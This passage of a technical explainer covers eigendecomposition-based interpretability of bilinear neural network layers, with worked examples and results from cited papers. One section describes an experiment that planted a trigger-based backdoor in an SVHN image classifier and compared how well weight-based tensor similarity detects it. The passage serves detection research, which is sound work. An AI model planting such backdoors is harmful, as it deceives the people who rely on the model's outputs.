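but the squares are not unique. Doubling w and halving v leaves the neuron's output unchanged and gives different squares. It is better to keep the rank-two matrix whole, which makes the sum a block term decomposition. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) and *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) give conditions under which such decompositions are unique. If a trained layer met conditions of this kind, its function would determine each cₕ and each symmetrized matrix up to scale. Factoring the quadratic (wₕ·x)(vₕ·x) would then recover the two weight vectors, apart from swapping and rescaling.

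Whether trained layers meet these conditions has to be tested, but a rough count suggests that large layers have much less freedom than the layer in the worked example. A layer in the six-layer TinyStories model has about 3.1 million weights, while its 512 outputs have a total of 67 million quadratic coefficients. A different set of 2,048 neurons would have to match all of those coefficients. The layer in the worked example has 12 weights and only six coefficients, so different weights can produce the same coefficients. This count is not a proof, because special weights can still allow exact substitutions in a large layer.

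### Comparing layers by function

The similarity score of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, called tensor similarity, makes it possible to compare two layers without matching up their neurons. In its simplest form it is the cosine between the two symmetrized tensors, that is, their inner product divided by the product of their norms. The inner product is proportional to a sum over all pairs of a neuron h in one layer and a neuron g in the other:

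Σₕ Σ_g (cₕ·c_g)[(wₕ·w_g)(vₕ·v_g) + (wₕ·v_g)(vₕ·w_g)]

The second product in the brackets accounts for swapping w and v. The two versions of the worked layer above have a tensor similarity of 1, but the cosine between their lists of stored weights is 0.29. The paper's experiments use a variant, also calculated from the weights alone, that measures how well two models' outputs agree on average over Gaussian random inputs.

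One experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when a trigger is present. The model had a single bilinear layer with 256 neurons and classified photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. During the backdoor phase, 10% of the training images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing.

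The researchers compared checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after the backdoor. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period and subtracted the average between checkpoints from different periods. A larger difference means the measure detects the change more clearly.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Stored weights | 0.15 |
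| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images gave the largest gap, but this requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and was most sensitive at the attacked output. However, it requires an earlier checkpoint for comparison, and a change at one output need not be malicious. The score also changed when the researchers taught the model the digit 9 normally, removed that digit from the training data and then restored it.

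These checkpoints came from a single training run, in which neurons keep their positions, so comparing them only weakly tests whether the measure is independent of the neurons. For a stricter test, the researchers used a second model with a different random seed. They subtracted this model's tensor before it learned the digit 9 from its tensor afterwards, then compared the original model with the difference. Similarity fell when the original model forgot the digit and recovered when it relearned it, even though the two models had developed their neurons separately.

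Comparing functions over all possible inputs can also give weight to differences that never matter in use. In a test on small bilinear networks, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. For the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, the correlation was only 0.61. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that no longer affected the result. They also acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting functional changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

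## Choosing the output direction

The interaction matrix depends on the output direction u, so its spectrum describes only the layer's output along u. In the worked example, the two eigenvectors are the same for every u = (a, b), and only the eigenvalues change. The eigenvalue is 2a + b/2 for (1, 1)/√2 and −b/2 for (1, −1)/√2.

| u | Quantity explained | Eigenvalue for (1, 1)/√2 | Eigenvalue for (1, −1)/√2 |
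|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First output | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Second output | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | First output plus twice the second | 3 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | First output minus the second | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Doubling u doubles every eigenvalue, so eigenvalues for different directions are only comparable if the vectors have similar lengths. Reversing u flips the sign of every eigenvalue. Researchers have taken u from a model's classes or tokens, differences between these, networks trained on the layer's activations, later layers, and the bilinear tensor itself.

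### Classes and tokens

A classifier's last step multiplies the final activations by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per class. The dot product of the activations and a class's row is that class's logit, the score from which the model calculates a probability. If the model has a single bilinear layer just before this step, using the row as u makes xᵀQx the entire logit. Pearce and colleagues did this for their digit classifiers and obtained ten interaction matrices, one per digit.

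In a language model, the unembedding matrix has one row per token and acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The eigenvectors for a token's row therefore describe only what the layer itself adds to that token's logit. This description is exact only if nothing rescales the activations between the layer and the unembedding. Normalization layers usually do rescale them, but the one-layer TinyStories model in the 2024 workshop paper had no normalization. In a deep model, an early layer also affects the logits through the layers after it, and the unembedding direction does not capture these indirect effects.

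With u fixed, one can also look up single interactions in Q without computing eigenvectors. In the one-layer model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the bilinear layer multiplies it with information about the current token. Pearce and colleagues looked for the pairs of earlier and current tokens that most favoured a quotation mark as the next token. For one head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs were a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

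Outputs can be continuous quantities as well as classes. *Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis*, an online write-up, trains a bilinear layer on the activity of up to 10,000 genes per cell. The layer's outputs include cell types and continuous quantities, such as a cell's position on the path from immature to mature. Each output has a gene-by-gene interaction matrix, and the write-up interprets the leading eigenvectors as groups of genes.

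However, its algebra wrongly replaces W and V with PW and PV and then drops P, which generally changes the function. Suppose the layer in the worked example had a single output, equal to the first neuron plus twice the second. For x = (2, 1) the correct output is 13, but the shortcut gives (3x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂) = 35. The shortcut also reduces each output to one product of two linear functions of the input, so each output's interaction matrix can have at most two nonzero eigenvalues.

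### Differences between logits

Classifiers and language models convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each exp(z_c) by the sum of all of them, where z_c is the logit of class c. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue for one class may therefore have no effect on the prediction, because the layer may raise every other logit equally. Differences avoid this problem, since

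z_a − z_b = log(p_a/p_b)

Suppose the outputs of the worked layer are the logits of two classes. The interaction matrix for the first class minus the one for the second has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the first class has the higher logit for every nonzero input. This is hard to see from the separate spectra, (2, 0) and (0.5, −0.5).

With two classes, the difference between their unembedding rows is the only direction that affects the prediction, and Pearce and colleagues used it for a model trained to recognize one target image. With more classes, the analyst has to choose a comparison. Subtracting the average of all the unembedding rows removes only the common shift, while subtracting the average of the rows for a few similar classes also removes whatever those classes share.

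In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues made the second kind of comparison for the token "swim" in the one-layer TinyStories model. When they used only the unembedding direction of "swim", some of the leading eigenvectors reflected grammar that would suit almost any verb. One responded to phrases such as "love to", which a verb usually follows. Another lowered the score when the next token should be the end of the contraction "let's", where no verb fits. They then subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs (run, climb, eat, see, smell, walk, fly, sit and sleep) from this direction. The output along the new direction is the layer's contribution to the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "swim" to the geometric mean of the other verbs' probabilities.

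The new eigenvectors had more to do with swimming. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water in which nobody swims, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the subtraction did not remove all the grammar. In stories set near water, the top positive eigenvector still responded to "love to", and it also responded to putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit".

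The strongest negative eigenvector lowered the score of "swim" in contexts full of swimming-related words. Pearce and colleagues suggest that it cancels cruder predictions already in the residual stream so that the layer can replace them with more specific ones. They saw the same pattern for other tokens but did not test this explanation. The descriptions of the eigenvectors are based on the inputs that activated them most, for one token in one small model. A different set of comparison verbs would give a different matrix.

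### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Layers in the middle of a deep model don't output class or token scores directly, so the ICLR paper takes output directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the layer's output y. An SAE has an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder vector fᵢ for each feature i. It computes the dot products eᵢ·y, keeps the largest (30 in the paper) and sets the rest to zero. The resulting values zᵢ are called the features' activations, and the SAE approximates y as the sum of zᵢfᵢ.

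The encoder vector is the right choice of u for predicting a feature's activation, because the SAE computes the activation from eᵢ·y. The decoder vector describes what the feature adds to the output once it is active. The two usually differ because decoder vectors overlap. Suppose f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the output contains only the second feature with strength 2, so y = (1.2, 1.6). Then f₁·y = 1.2, although the first feature is absent. The encoder vector e₁ = (1, −0.75) corrects for the overlap because e₁·f₁ = 1 and e₁·f₂ = 0, so e₁·y = 0. In the worked layer, setting u = f₁ gives eigenvalues 2 and 0, while u = e₁ gives 1.625 and 0.375.

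An SAE usually has more features than the output has dimensions, so its encoder vectors cannot cancel every overlap. Setting small values to zero removes some of the remaining interference. The eigenvectors explain eᵢ·y exactly, but not whether it is among the 30 largest values and therefore kept, because that depends on all the other features.

On the input side the decoder vectors are the useful ones, since they describe what each active feature adds to x. If a second SAE approximates x as the sum of z_b f_b over its own features, then

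eᵢ·y ≈ Σ_b Σ_c z_b z_c (f_bᵀQf_c)

The numbers f_bᵀQf_c measure how strongly each pair of input features affects the output feature. Pearce and colleagues used them to find which pairs contribute most to a chosen feature. The formula is approximate because an SAE does not reconstruct its input perfectly.

Taking output directions from an SAE makes the method depend on data, although it is meant to work without it. Pearce and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach. Training the SAE on other text, or for longer, can change its directions even though the layer's weights stay the same. In their tests, training time strongly affected how well a few eigenvectors predicted feature activations. The SAE may also lack a direction for a mechanism that never operates on the SAE's training data. Once u is fixed, however, the decomposition uses only the layer's weights.

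To study a particular concept, researchers can instead use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from activations. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, studied an agent trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They trained probes to detect cheese at one location, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any.

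The agent's layers were convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position of an image and produce several numbers, called channels, at each position. An output direction for such a layer has one entry per channel, but the probe had a weight for every channel at every position. Oozeer and colleagues therefore arranged the probe's weights in a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, and applied the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where the aᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, as are the bᵢ, and the coefficients σᵢ are in decreasing order. They used a₁ as the output direction. It accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 such directions were needed to account for 90%.

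The spectrum for a₁ had many nonzero eigenvalues, whereas that for any single channel had two. Oozeer and colleagues conclude that single channels are not an informative basis, but the difference follows from the architecture. These convolutions had no output matrix P, so each channel was a single neuron, which has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Almost any mixture of several channels, even a meaningless one, would have more.

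A probe can also detect information that a layer passes along but did not compute. Each of the agent's residual blocks added the output of a bilinear convolution to a copy of the block's input. Probes on this sum had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of over 99%, while probes on the convolution's output alone had scores from 0 to 69%. The layer's own contribution to the signal is therefore worth checking before decomposing the layer along a probe's direction.

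### Eigenvectors of a later layer

When one bilinear layer feeds directly into another, the second layer can supply directions for the first. Let h be the first layer's output. Decomposing the second layer along u gives Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)². Each vᵢ is a vector in the first layer's output space, so it can serve as an output direction there. If μᵢⱼ and rᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the resulting interaction matrix, then

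u·y = Σᵢ λᵢ [Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(rᵢⱼ·x)²]²

For example, we can stack two copies of the worked layer and take u = (1, 2) at the top. For x = (2, 1) the first copy outputs h = (9, 2), and the second copy's output along u is 11² + 2 × 18 = 157. The second copy's eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 3 and −1, and their dot products with h are about 7.78 and 4.95. This gives 3 × 60.5 − 24.5 = 157. Using these eigenvectors as directions in the first copy gives

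7.78 ≈ 1.77 × 4.5 − 0.35 × 0.5 and 4.95 ≈ 1.06 × 4.5 + 0.35 × 0.5

where 4.5 and 0.5 are the squared dot products of the input with the first copy's eigenvectors.

The workshop paper repeats this step down to the first layer of networks made only of bilinear layers, producing a tree in which each eigenvector branches into the eigenvectors of the layer below. With L layers of width d, one starting direction leads to d^L eigenvectors at the first layer, or 90,000 for two layers of width 300 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for six layers of width 512. The number of stored weights grows only linearly with depth, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note. The tree is also highly redundant, since every matrix at the first layer is a weighted sum of the same d interaction matrices. Pearce and colleagues regard the full tree as a theoretical tool that is unlikely to be useful for realistic models.

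They did apply it to a two-layer digit classifier. For most digits, the second layer had one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative eigenvalue, so only two branches needed much attention. In the positive branch for the digit 6, the first-layer eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues showed sharp lines specific to a 6, and those with negative eigenvalues showed vague shapes unlike a 6. In the negative branch, the positive ones showed sharp lines that do not belong to a 6, and the negative ones showed vague 6-like shapes. (The signs within a branch depend on an arbitrary choice of sign for the second-layer eigenvector.)

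Pearce and colleagues suggest that this arrangement separates true 6s from lookalikes. A vague resemblance to a 6 activates the negative branch, which lowers the score, and only the sharp lines of a true 6 activate the positive branch strongly enough to outweigh it. This is also a hypothesis based on looking at the eigenvectors.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) avoids the exponential growth by finding one set of directions for each connection between layers, instead of a new set for every branch. The algorithm first works from input to output, making each layer's weight tensor orthonormal and moving the leftover factor into the next layer. It then works back from the output to find the directions at each connection that contribute most to the network as a whole. The amount of computation grows linearly with depth, but with the fourth power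 of the width.

Dooms and colleagues tested this on a three-layer classifier of house numbers with a test accuracy of about 85%. By their measure, the four connections had effective dimensions between 2 and 13. Decomposing each layer separately gave values between 83 and 229, so that approach missed most of the low-dimensional structure. To get separate directions for each digit, they still used the last layer's eigenvectors, which they traced back to the image as if the earlier layers were linear. This approximation suited the network because interactions with a constant input, which act linearly, made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices. It would fail in a network whose early layers mainly multiply features together.

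### Directions from the tensor itself

If there are no meaningful directions to start from, the weights can supply some. The ICLR paper writes each output coordinate's interaction matrix as one long row and stacks the rows, which flattens B into a matrix with d_out rows and d_in² columns, where d_out and d_in are the lengths of the layer's output and input. Its SVD gives

B = Σᵢ σᵢ u⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊗ q⁽ⁱ⁾

Each u⁽ⁱ⁾ is an output direction. Each q⁽ⁱ⁾ is a vector that can be reshaped into a symmetric d_in × d_in matrix and then decomposed into eigenvectors.

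Since the directions u⁽ⁱ⁾ are perpendicular unit vectors, the interaction matrix for u⁽ⁱ⁾ is σᵢq⁽ⁱ⁾. The procedure is therefore the usual one with u = u⁽ⁱ⁾. The first direction is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of the squared entries of Q, which equals the sum of Q's squared eigenvalues.

Pearce and colleagues call this a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), although they flatten the tensor along only one axis. A full HOSVD flattens it along each axis separately and produces a Tucker decomposition, which Tarasov and colleagues define as a smaller core tensor multiplied along each axis by a separate matrix. A full HOSVD would also give the inputs a shared set of directions, but the core tensor would generally contain interactions between those directions.

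For the six-layer TinyStories model, the flattened matrix has 512 rows and 262,144 columns. We can avoid building it, because the directions u⁽ⁱ⁾ are also the eigenvectors of the 512 by 512 matrix G of inner products between interaction matrices, with eigenvalues σᵢ². The layer's weights give G directly:

G = PKPᵀ, with K_hg = ½[(w_h·w_g)(v_h·v_g) + (w_h·v_g)(v_h·w_g)]

In the worked layer, G = [[4, 1], [1, ½]]. Its eigenvalues are about 4.27 and 0.23, and the first direction is roughly (0.97, 0.26), which lies mostly along the first output.

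On the digit classifier, the first direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second direction was more concentrated in the top half of the image and separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Some directions mostly reflected a single digit, and the less important ones were hard to describe. Pearce and colleagues found the results no easier to interpret than the digits' own eigenvectors, but they expect the method to be more useful for models with many classes.

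The ranking measures the size of the weights, which may differ from their effect on predictions. For example, a direction that raises all the logits equally could rank first, although it would not change the softmax output. Subtracting the average unembedding row before computing the SVD removes this particular problem.

### Combining many directions

Enough directions together describe the whole layer. Let u₁, …, u_m be the columns of a matrix U, and suppose that they span the output space. The pseudoinverse U⁺, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that are not square, then satisfies UU⁺ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If u⁺ₖ is row k of U⁺ and Qₖ is the interaction matrix for uₖ, the symmetrized tensor is

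B = Σₖ u⁺ₖ ⊗ Qₖ

To recover the layer's output, we multiply the output along each uₖ by u⁺ₖ, the kth row of U⁺, and add up the results. With u₁ = (1, 2) and u₂ = (1, −1) in the worked layer, the rows of U⁺ are (⅓, ⅓) and (⅔, −⅓). For x = (2, 1), the outputs along u₁ and u₂ are 13 and 7, and 13(⅓, ⅓) + 7(⅔, −⅓) = (9, 2), which is the correct output. Multiplying by u₁ and u₂ instead would give (20, 19), because they are not orthonormal.

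The formula also works when there are more directions than output dimensions, as with an SAE's encoder vectors, provided the directions span the output space. Pearce and colleagues state in their derivation that uₖ·u⁺ⱼ is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise. This is true only for linearly independent directions, but the reconstruction needs only UU⁺ = I. If the directions do not span the output space, the formula recovers only the part of the output that lies in their span. For instance, ten class directions account for all ten logits but not for the rest of a 512-dimensional output.

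A complete reconstruction of the TinyStories layer uses 512 directions with 512 eigenvectors each, or 262,144 eigenvector terms, far more than the layer's 2,048 neurons. The eigenvectors for one direction are perpendicular to each other, but those for different directions can overlap. An input that matches an eigenvector for the digit 3 may therefore also activate eigenvectors for other digits, and two overlapping eigenvectors may reflect a single feature that the model uses for both classes. To find such cases, Oozeer and colleagues suggest measuring the cosine similarity between the important eigenvectors of different directions, but they did not try it.

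## Reading eigenvectors and eigenvalues

In each term λ(v·x)² of the decomposition, the weights fix the eigenvector v and the eigenvalue λ, and only the dot product v·x changes with the input. Pearce and colleagues call the value of the whole term the eigenvector's activation.

Since a square is never negative, the sign of λ alone determines whether a term raises or lowers the output along u. In the worked layer with u = (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1. The input (1, 1) lies along the first eigenvector, so the two terms are 6 and 0. The input (1, −1) lies along the second, so the terms are 0 and −2.

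Neuroscientists had already interpreted quadratic forms this way, as models of how cells respond to stimuli. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) describes such a model as applying linear filters to the stimulus, squaring the results, summing them with the eigenvalues as weights, and passing the sum through a nonlinear function. The output of a bilinear layer along u has the same form without the final nonlinear function. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, also rewrite a quadratic form as a two-layer network, whose squared units are excitatory or inhibitory depending on the signs of their eigenvalues.

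### Positive and negative entries of an eigenvector

An input along v and an input along −v produce the same activation, so the overall sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, but the relative signs of its entries matter. For example, if v = (1, −1)/√2 and each entry of the input x is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give (v·x)² = ½, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) give 0. This is the pattern of an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its inputs is on. With v = (1, 1)/√2, the two entries reinforce each other, giving ½ when one is on and 2 when both are.

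Pearce and colleagues draw eigenvectors with positive entries in blue and negative entries in red. An image that overlaps strongly with either the blue or the red regions produces a large activation, and one that overlaps equally with both produces almost none. If the eigenvalue is positive, bright pixels in the red region raise the output just as bright pixels in the blue region do, provided the other region is dark.

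### Interactions between features

The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix do not interact. For two different eigenvectors, vᵢᵀQvⱼ = λⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) = 0, so the output contains no product of vᵢ·x and vⱼ·x. Adding a multiple of vᵢ to the input changes only the ith term, λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

The features in the input can still interact, because they need not lie along eigenvectors. If x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, a single eigenvector term is

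λ(a₁(v·d₁) + a₂(v·d₂))²

and multiplying it out gives the product a₁a₂ with the coefficient 2λ(v·d₁)(v·d₂). An eigenvector that overlaps with two features therefore contributes to their interaction. To get the full interaction, we add up these coefficients over all the eigenvectors, and terms with opposite eigenvalues may cancel. The absence of cross-terms also says nothing about the data. Two eigenvectors may often be active on the same inputs, and Pearce and colleagues suggest in their workshop paper that some may make more sense in combination with others.

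### The input that maximizes the output

Let θᵢ be the angle between x and vᵢ. The output along u is then

xᵀQx = |x|² Σᵢ λᵢ cos²θᵢ

The squared cosines add up to 1, so the output is the squared length of the input times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For x = (2, 1) in the worked layer, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, and multiplying by |x|² = 5 gives 13, as before. Among inputs of a given length, the output is therefore highest along the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue and lowest along the eigenvector with the lowest.

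Berkes and Wiskott argue that only these two extreme eigenvectors should be read directly as pictures of what the function responds to. They treat the others as changes that one can make to the best input. If we rotate the best input v₁ by an angle θ towards another eigenvector vᵢ, the output becomes

λ₁ − (λ₁ − λᵢ) sin²θ

When λᵢ is close to λ₁, even a large rotation barely lowers the output, so vᵢ describes a variation that the function tolerates.

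The examples come from quadratic functions learned from moving 16 by 16 patches of natural images. One function had two leading eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues. Both looked like a small patch of parallel stripes, with the second shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Mixing the two moves the stripes, so the function responds to stripes of one orientation regardless of exact position. Its two most negative eigenvectors showed stripes at right angles to these, and such stripes lower the output. In another case, an eigenvector that was hard to interpret by itself bent the stripes when added to the best input.

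Berkes and Wiskott also warn that the best input may be unlike anything in the data, and other inputs may then matter more for describing the function in practice. If the function has a linear part, as a bilinear layer with biases does, the best input is generally not an eigenvector of Q.

### The spectrum of a single neuron

The eigenvalues of a single neuron's interaction matrix, quoted earlier, follow from a short calculation. Here w and v are again the neuron's rows of W and V. Let ŵ and v̂ be the two weight vectors scaled to length one, and let c = ŵ·v̂ be the cosine of the angle between them. The neuron's interaction matrix is Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). Multiplying it by the sum ŵ + v̂ gives

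Q(ŵ + v̂) = ½[w|v|(1 + c) + v|w|(1 + c)] = ½|w||v|(1 + c)(ŵ + v̂)

so the sum is an eigenvector. The same calculation for the difference gives

Q(ŵ − v̂) = ½[−w|v|(1 − c) + v|w|(1 − c)] = −½|w||v|(1 − c)(ŵ − v̂)

Since |w||v|c = w·v, the two eigenvalues are

½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|)

The matrix maps any vector perpendicular to both w and v to zero, so the remaining eigenvalues are all zero. If w and v are parallel, one of ŵ ± v̂ is zero and only one nonzero eigenvalue remains.

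The two eigenvalues always differ by |w||v|, and the angle between the weight vectors determines how much of this difference lies above zero and how much lies below. The table shows the case |w||v| = 1.

| Angle between w and v | Positive eigenvalue | Negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | none |
| 60° | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 180° | none | −1 |

A neuron with parallel weight vectors, like the first neuron of the example layer, computes a plain square. The second neuron has perpendicular weight vectors and computes x₁x₂, with eigenvalues ½ and −½.

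### Opposite eigenvalues as a product

When each input is either off (0) or on (1), x₁x₂ is an AND gate. Its two eigenvector terms, ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)², take the following values.

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The positive eigenvector alone suggests that either input can raise the output by itself. The negative eigenvector exactly cancels this response to single inputs. Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore indicate an AND-like product, and an analyst has to read their eigenvectors together. Unlike a logical AND, the product also depends on the signs of its inputs. The input (1, −1) gives −1, and (−1, −1) gives 1.

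We can recover the two factors from any such pair. If the eigenvalues are α and −β, with α and β positive, and the eigenvectors are p and q, then

α(p·x)² − β(q·x)² = [(√α p + √β q)·x][(√α p − √β q)·x]

When the eigenvalues are equal in magnitude, the two factors lie along the sum and the difference of the eigenvectors. In general, the cosine of the angle between the factors is (α − β)/(α + β).

As with the worked layer, an analyst cannot tell from the interaction matrix alone whether the layer multiplies two features or subtracts the square of one from the square of another. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing which directions the input features follow. Pairs of eigenvalues with roughly equal size and opposite sign also occur by chance, since the spectrum of a large random symmetric matrix is nearly symmetric around zero. A pair is informative only if it stands out from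 the other eigenvalues.

### Strokes and edges in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first read eigenvectors in classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each model has an embedding matrix E that turns the pixels into the bilinear layer's input, one bilinear layer, and an unembedding matrix. If the vector z lists the pixel values, then x = Ez, and

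v·x = (Eᵀv)·z

Eᵀv has one number per pixel, so we can display it as an image that shows how each pixel affects the dot product. The eigenvectors for one digit are perpendicular to each other, but their images may not be, because multiplying by Eᵀ generally changes angles.

In the digit models, most of the leading positive eigenvectors looked like all or part of the digit. In the workshop paper, those for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resembled complete digits, while those for 4 and 5 emphasized particular strokes. That paper ranked the eigenvectors by their average activation on the data, which favours complete digits because they overlap with more of each image. The ICLR paper ranked them by eigenvalue. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom segment. Under Berkes and Wiskott's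 interpretation, the first two could together describe one stroke detector that tolerates small shifts.

The negative eigenvectors tended to show features that would turn the digit into a different one. For the digit 4, the first negative eigenvector highlighted a pattern that would usually make the image a 9. For the digit 5, one showed an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke.

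In the clothing models, the leading eigenvectors mostly detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs and the neck and sleeve areas of shirts and coats. This results directly from the XOR-like behaviour. Where a positive strip borders a negative one, equal brightness on both sides cancels, but brightness on only one side produces a large activation, whichever side it is.

An image of one eigenvector can be misleading on its own. In the workshop paper, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, such as the crossbar of a 4. Pearce and colleagues expect the negative term to cancel the positive one on 4s, but they do not report the two values for any particular 4.

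The ICLR paper examines two individual predictions. The first is a badly drawn 5, which the model classified correctly. The positive terms were about equally large for the digits 5, 6 and 8, and the model chose 5 because the negative terms for that digit were much smaller. The second is a 2 that the model mistook for a 7. Its top stroke was fairly flat and its diagonal fairly steep, so it matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2, which have more curved shapes. The negative terms mattered little here.

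Training affects how readable the pictures are. Without regularization (measures that discourage overfitting to the training data), the eigenvectors were noisy and had large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely lit. Adding random noise during training removed most of this and raised validation accuracy in the workshop paper from 98.05% to 98.34%. Combining noise with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the cleanest pictures but no better accuracy than using neither. Equally accurate models can therefore differ greatly in how readable their eigenvectors are. Pearce and colleagues see stray values at the edges as a way to detect overfitting without test images. When they shifted the training images by up to seven pixels, a form of data augmentation, the same pattern appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions.

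Eigenvectors can look interpretable even when the decomposition does not describe the layer exactly. In a similar experiment, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* puts an activation function back into the gate, then decomposes the interaction matrices as if the layer were bilinear. The leading eigenvectors again resembled digits and clothes. Over five runs, their cosine similarity with the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer was about 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5. But with the paper's settings, the gate turns a value of 1 into 0.66 and a value of 2 into about 1. This response is far from linear, so the sum of the eigenvector terms no longer equals the layer's output.

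### Recovering a known labelling rule

Interpreting a picture of a stroke is partly subjective, so Pearce and colleagues also tried a task whose rule they knew, taken from a 2023 interpretability challenge by Stephen Casper. In the challenge, a network labels MNIST images as true or false, and contestants have to discover the rule. An image is true if it closely resembles one particular image of a 1, or that same image with light and dark swapped. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had previously worked out the rule by combining several methods with the original dataset and a hint. The eigendecomposition does not apply to the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues analyzed a bilinear model for the same task, using the difference between its two logits.

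The spectrum had one large positive eigenvalue, with the others at or near zero. The corresponding eigenvector showed the target image, with positive values along the stroke and negative values in the background. One squared dot product with this eigenvector is enough for both halves of the rule. If t lists the target's pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the eigenvector is t with its average subtracted from every pixel, then the eigenvector's entries add up to zero. Its dot product with the complement 1 − t is therefore the negative of its dot product with t, so the two squares are equal.

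The model's biases contributed negatively, so they acted as the threshold for classifying an image as true. Two smaller eigenvectors appeared to reflect chance patterns in the training data, and one of them penalized diagonal structures. Both disappeared with stronger regularization.

This is a clearer success than the digit pictures because there is a correct answer to compare with. But the case favours the method, since the rule depends on similarity to a single image, regardless of sign, and one eigenvector term computes almost exactly that. A rule that combined several unrelated patterns would be a harder test.

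### Negation in a language model

The third example is a product of two features in the six-layer TinyStories model. A language model's eigenvectors can't be displayed as images, so Pearce and colleagues compared them with directions whose meaning they already had some evidence for. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers and studied two output features in layer 4. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other raises the probability of negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". Pearce and colleagues call them the not-good and not-bad features, after the phrases they help produce. Their decoder vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

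For the not-good feature, the strongest interactions were between input features for negation and input features that favour negative words. Each kind had almost no interaction with itself. When the context favours negative words and the current word is "not", the layer therefore shifts the prediction towards positive words. An input feature that favours positive words interacted with negation in the opposite way, lowering the output. (One sentence in the paper describes the features that favour negative words as positive, which contradicts its main account.)

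The spectrum for the not-good feature had two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66. For comparison, interactions between typical pairs of features had a standard deviation of 0.004, and a random symmetric 512 by 512 matrix with entries of that standard deviation would have eigenvalues between about −0.18 and 0.18. By the formula for factoring a pair, the two outliers together are equivalent to multiplying the input's projections onto two directions 92 degrees apart, up to a scale factor, which is close to a pure product of perpendicular features.

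A small calculation shows how the pair produces the AND-like behaviour. Suppose a sentiment feature has the dot product a with both eigenvectors, while a negation feature has the dot product b with the positive eigenvector and −b with the negative one. With both features present, the two terms add up to

0.62(a + b)² − 0.66(a − b)² = 2.56ab − 0.04(a² + b²)

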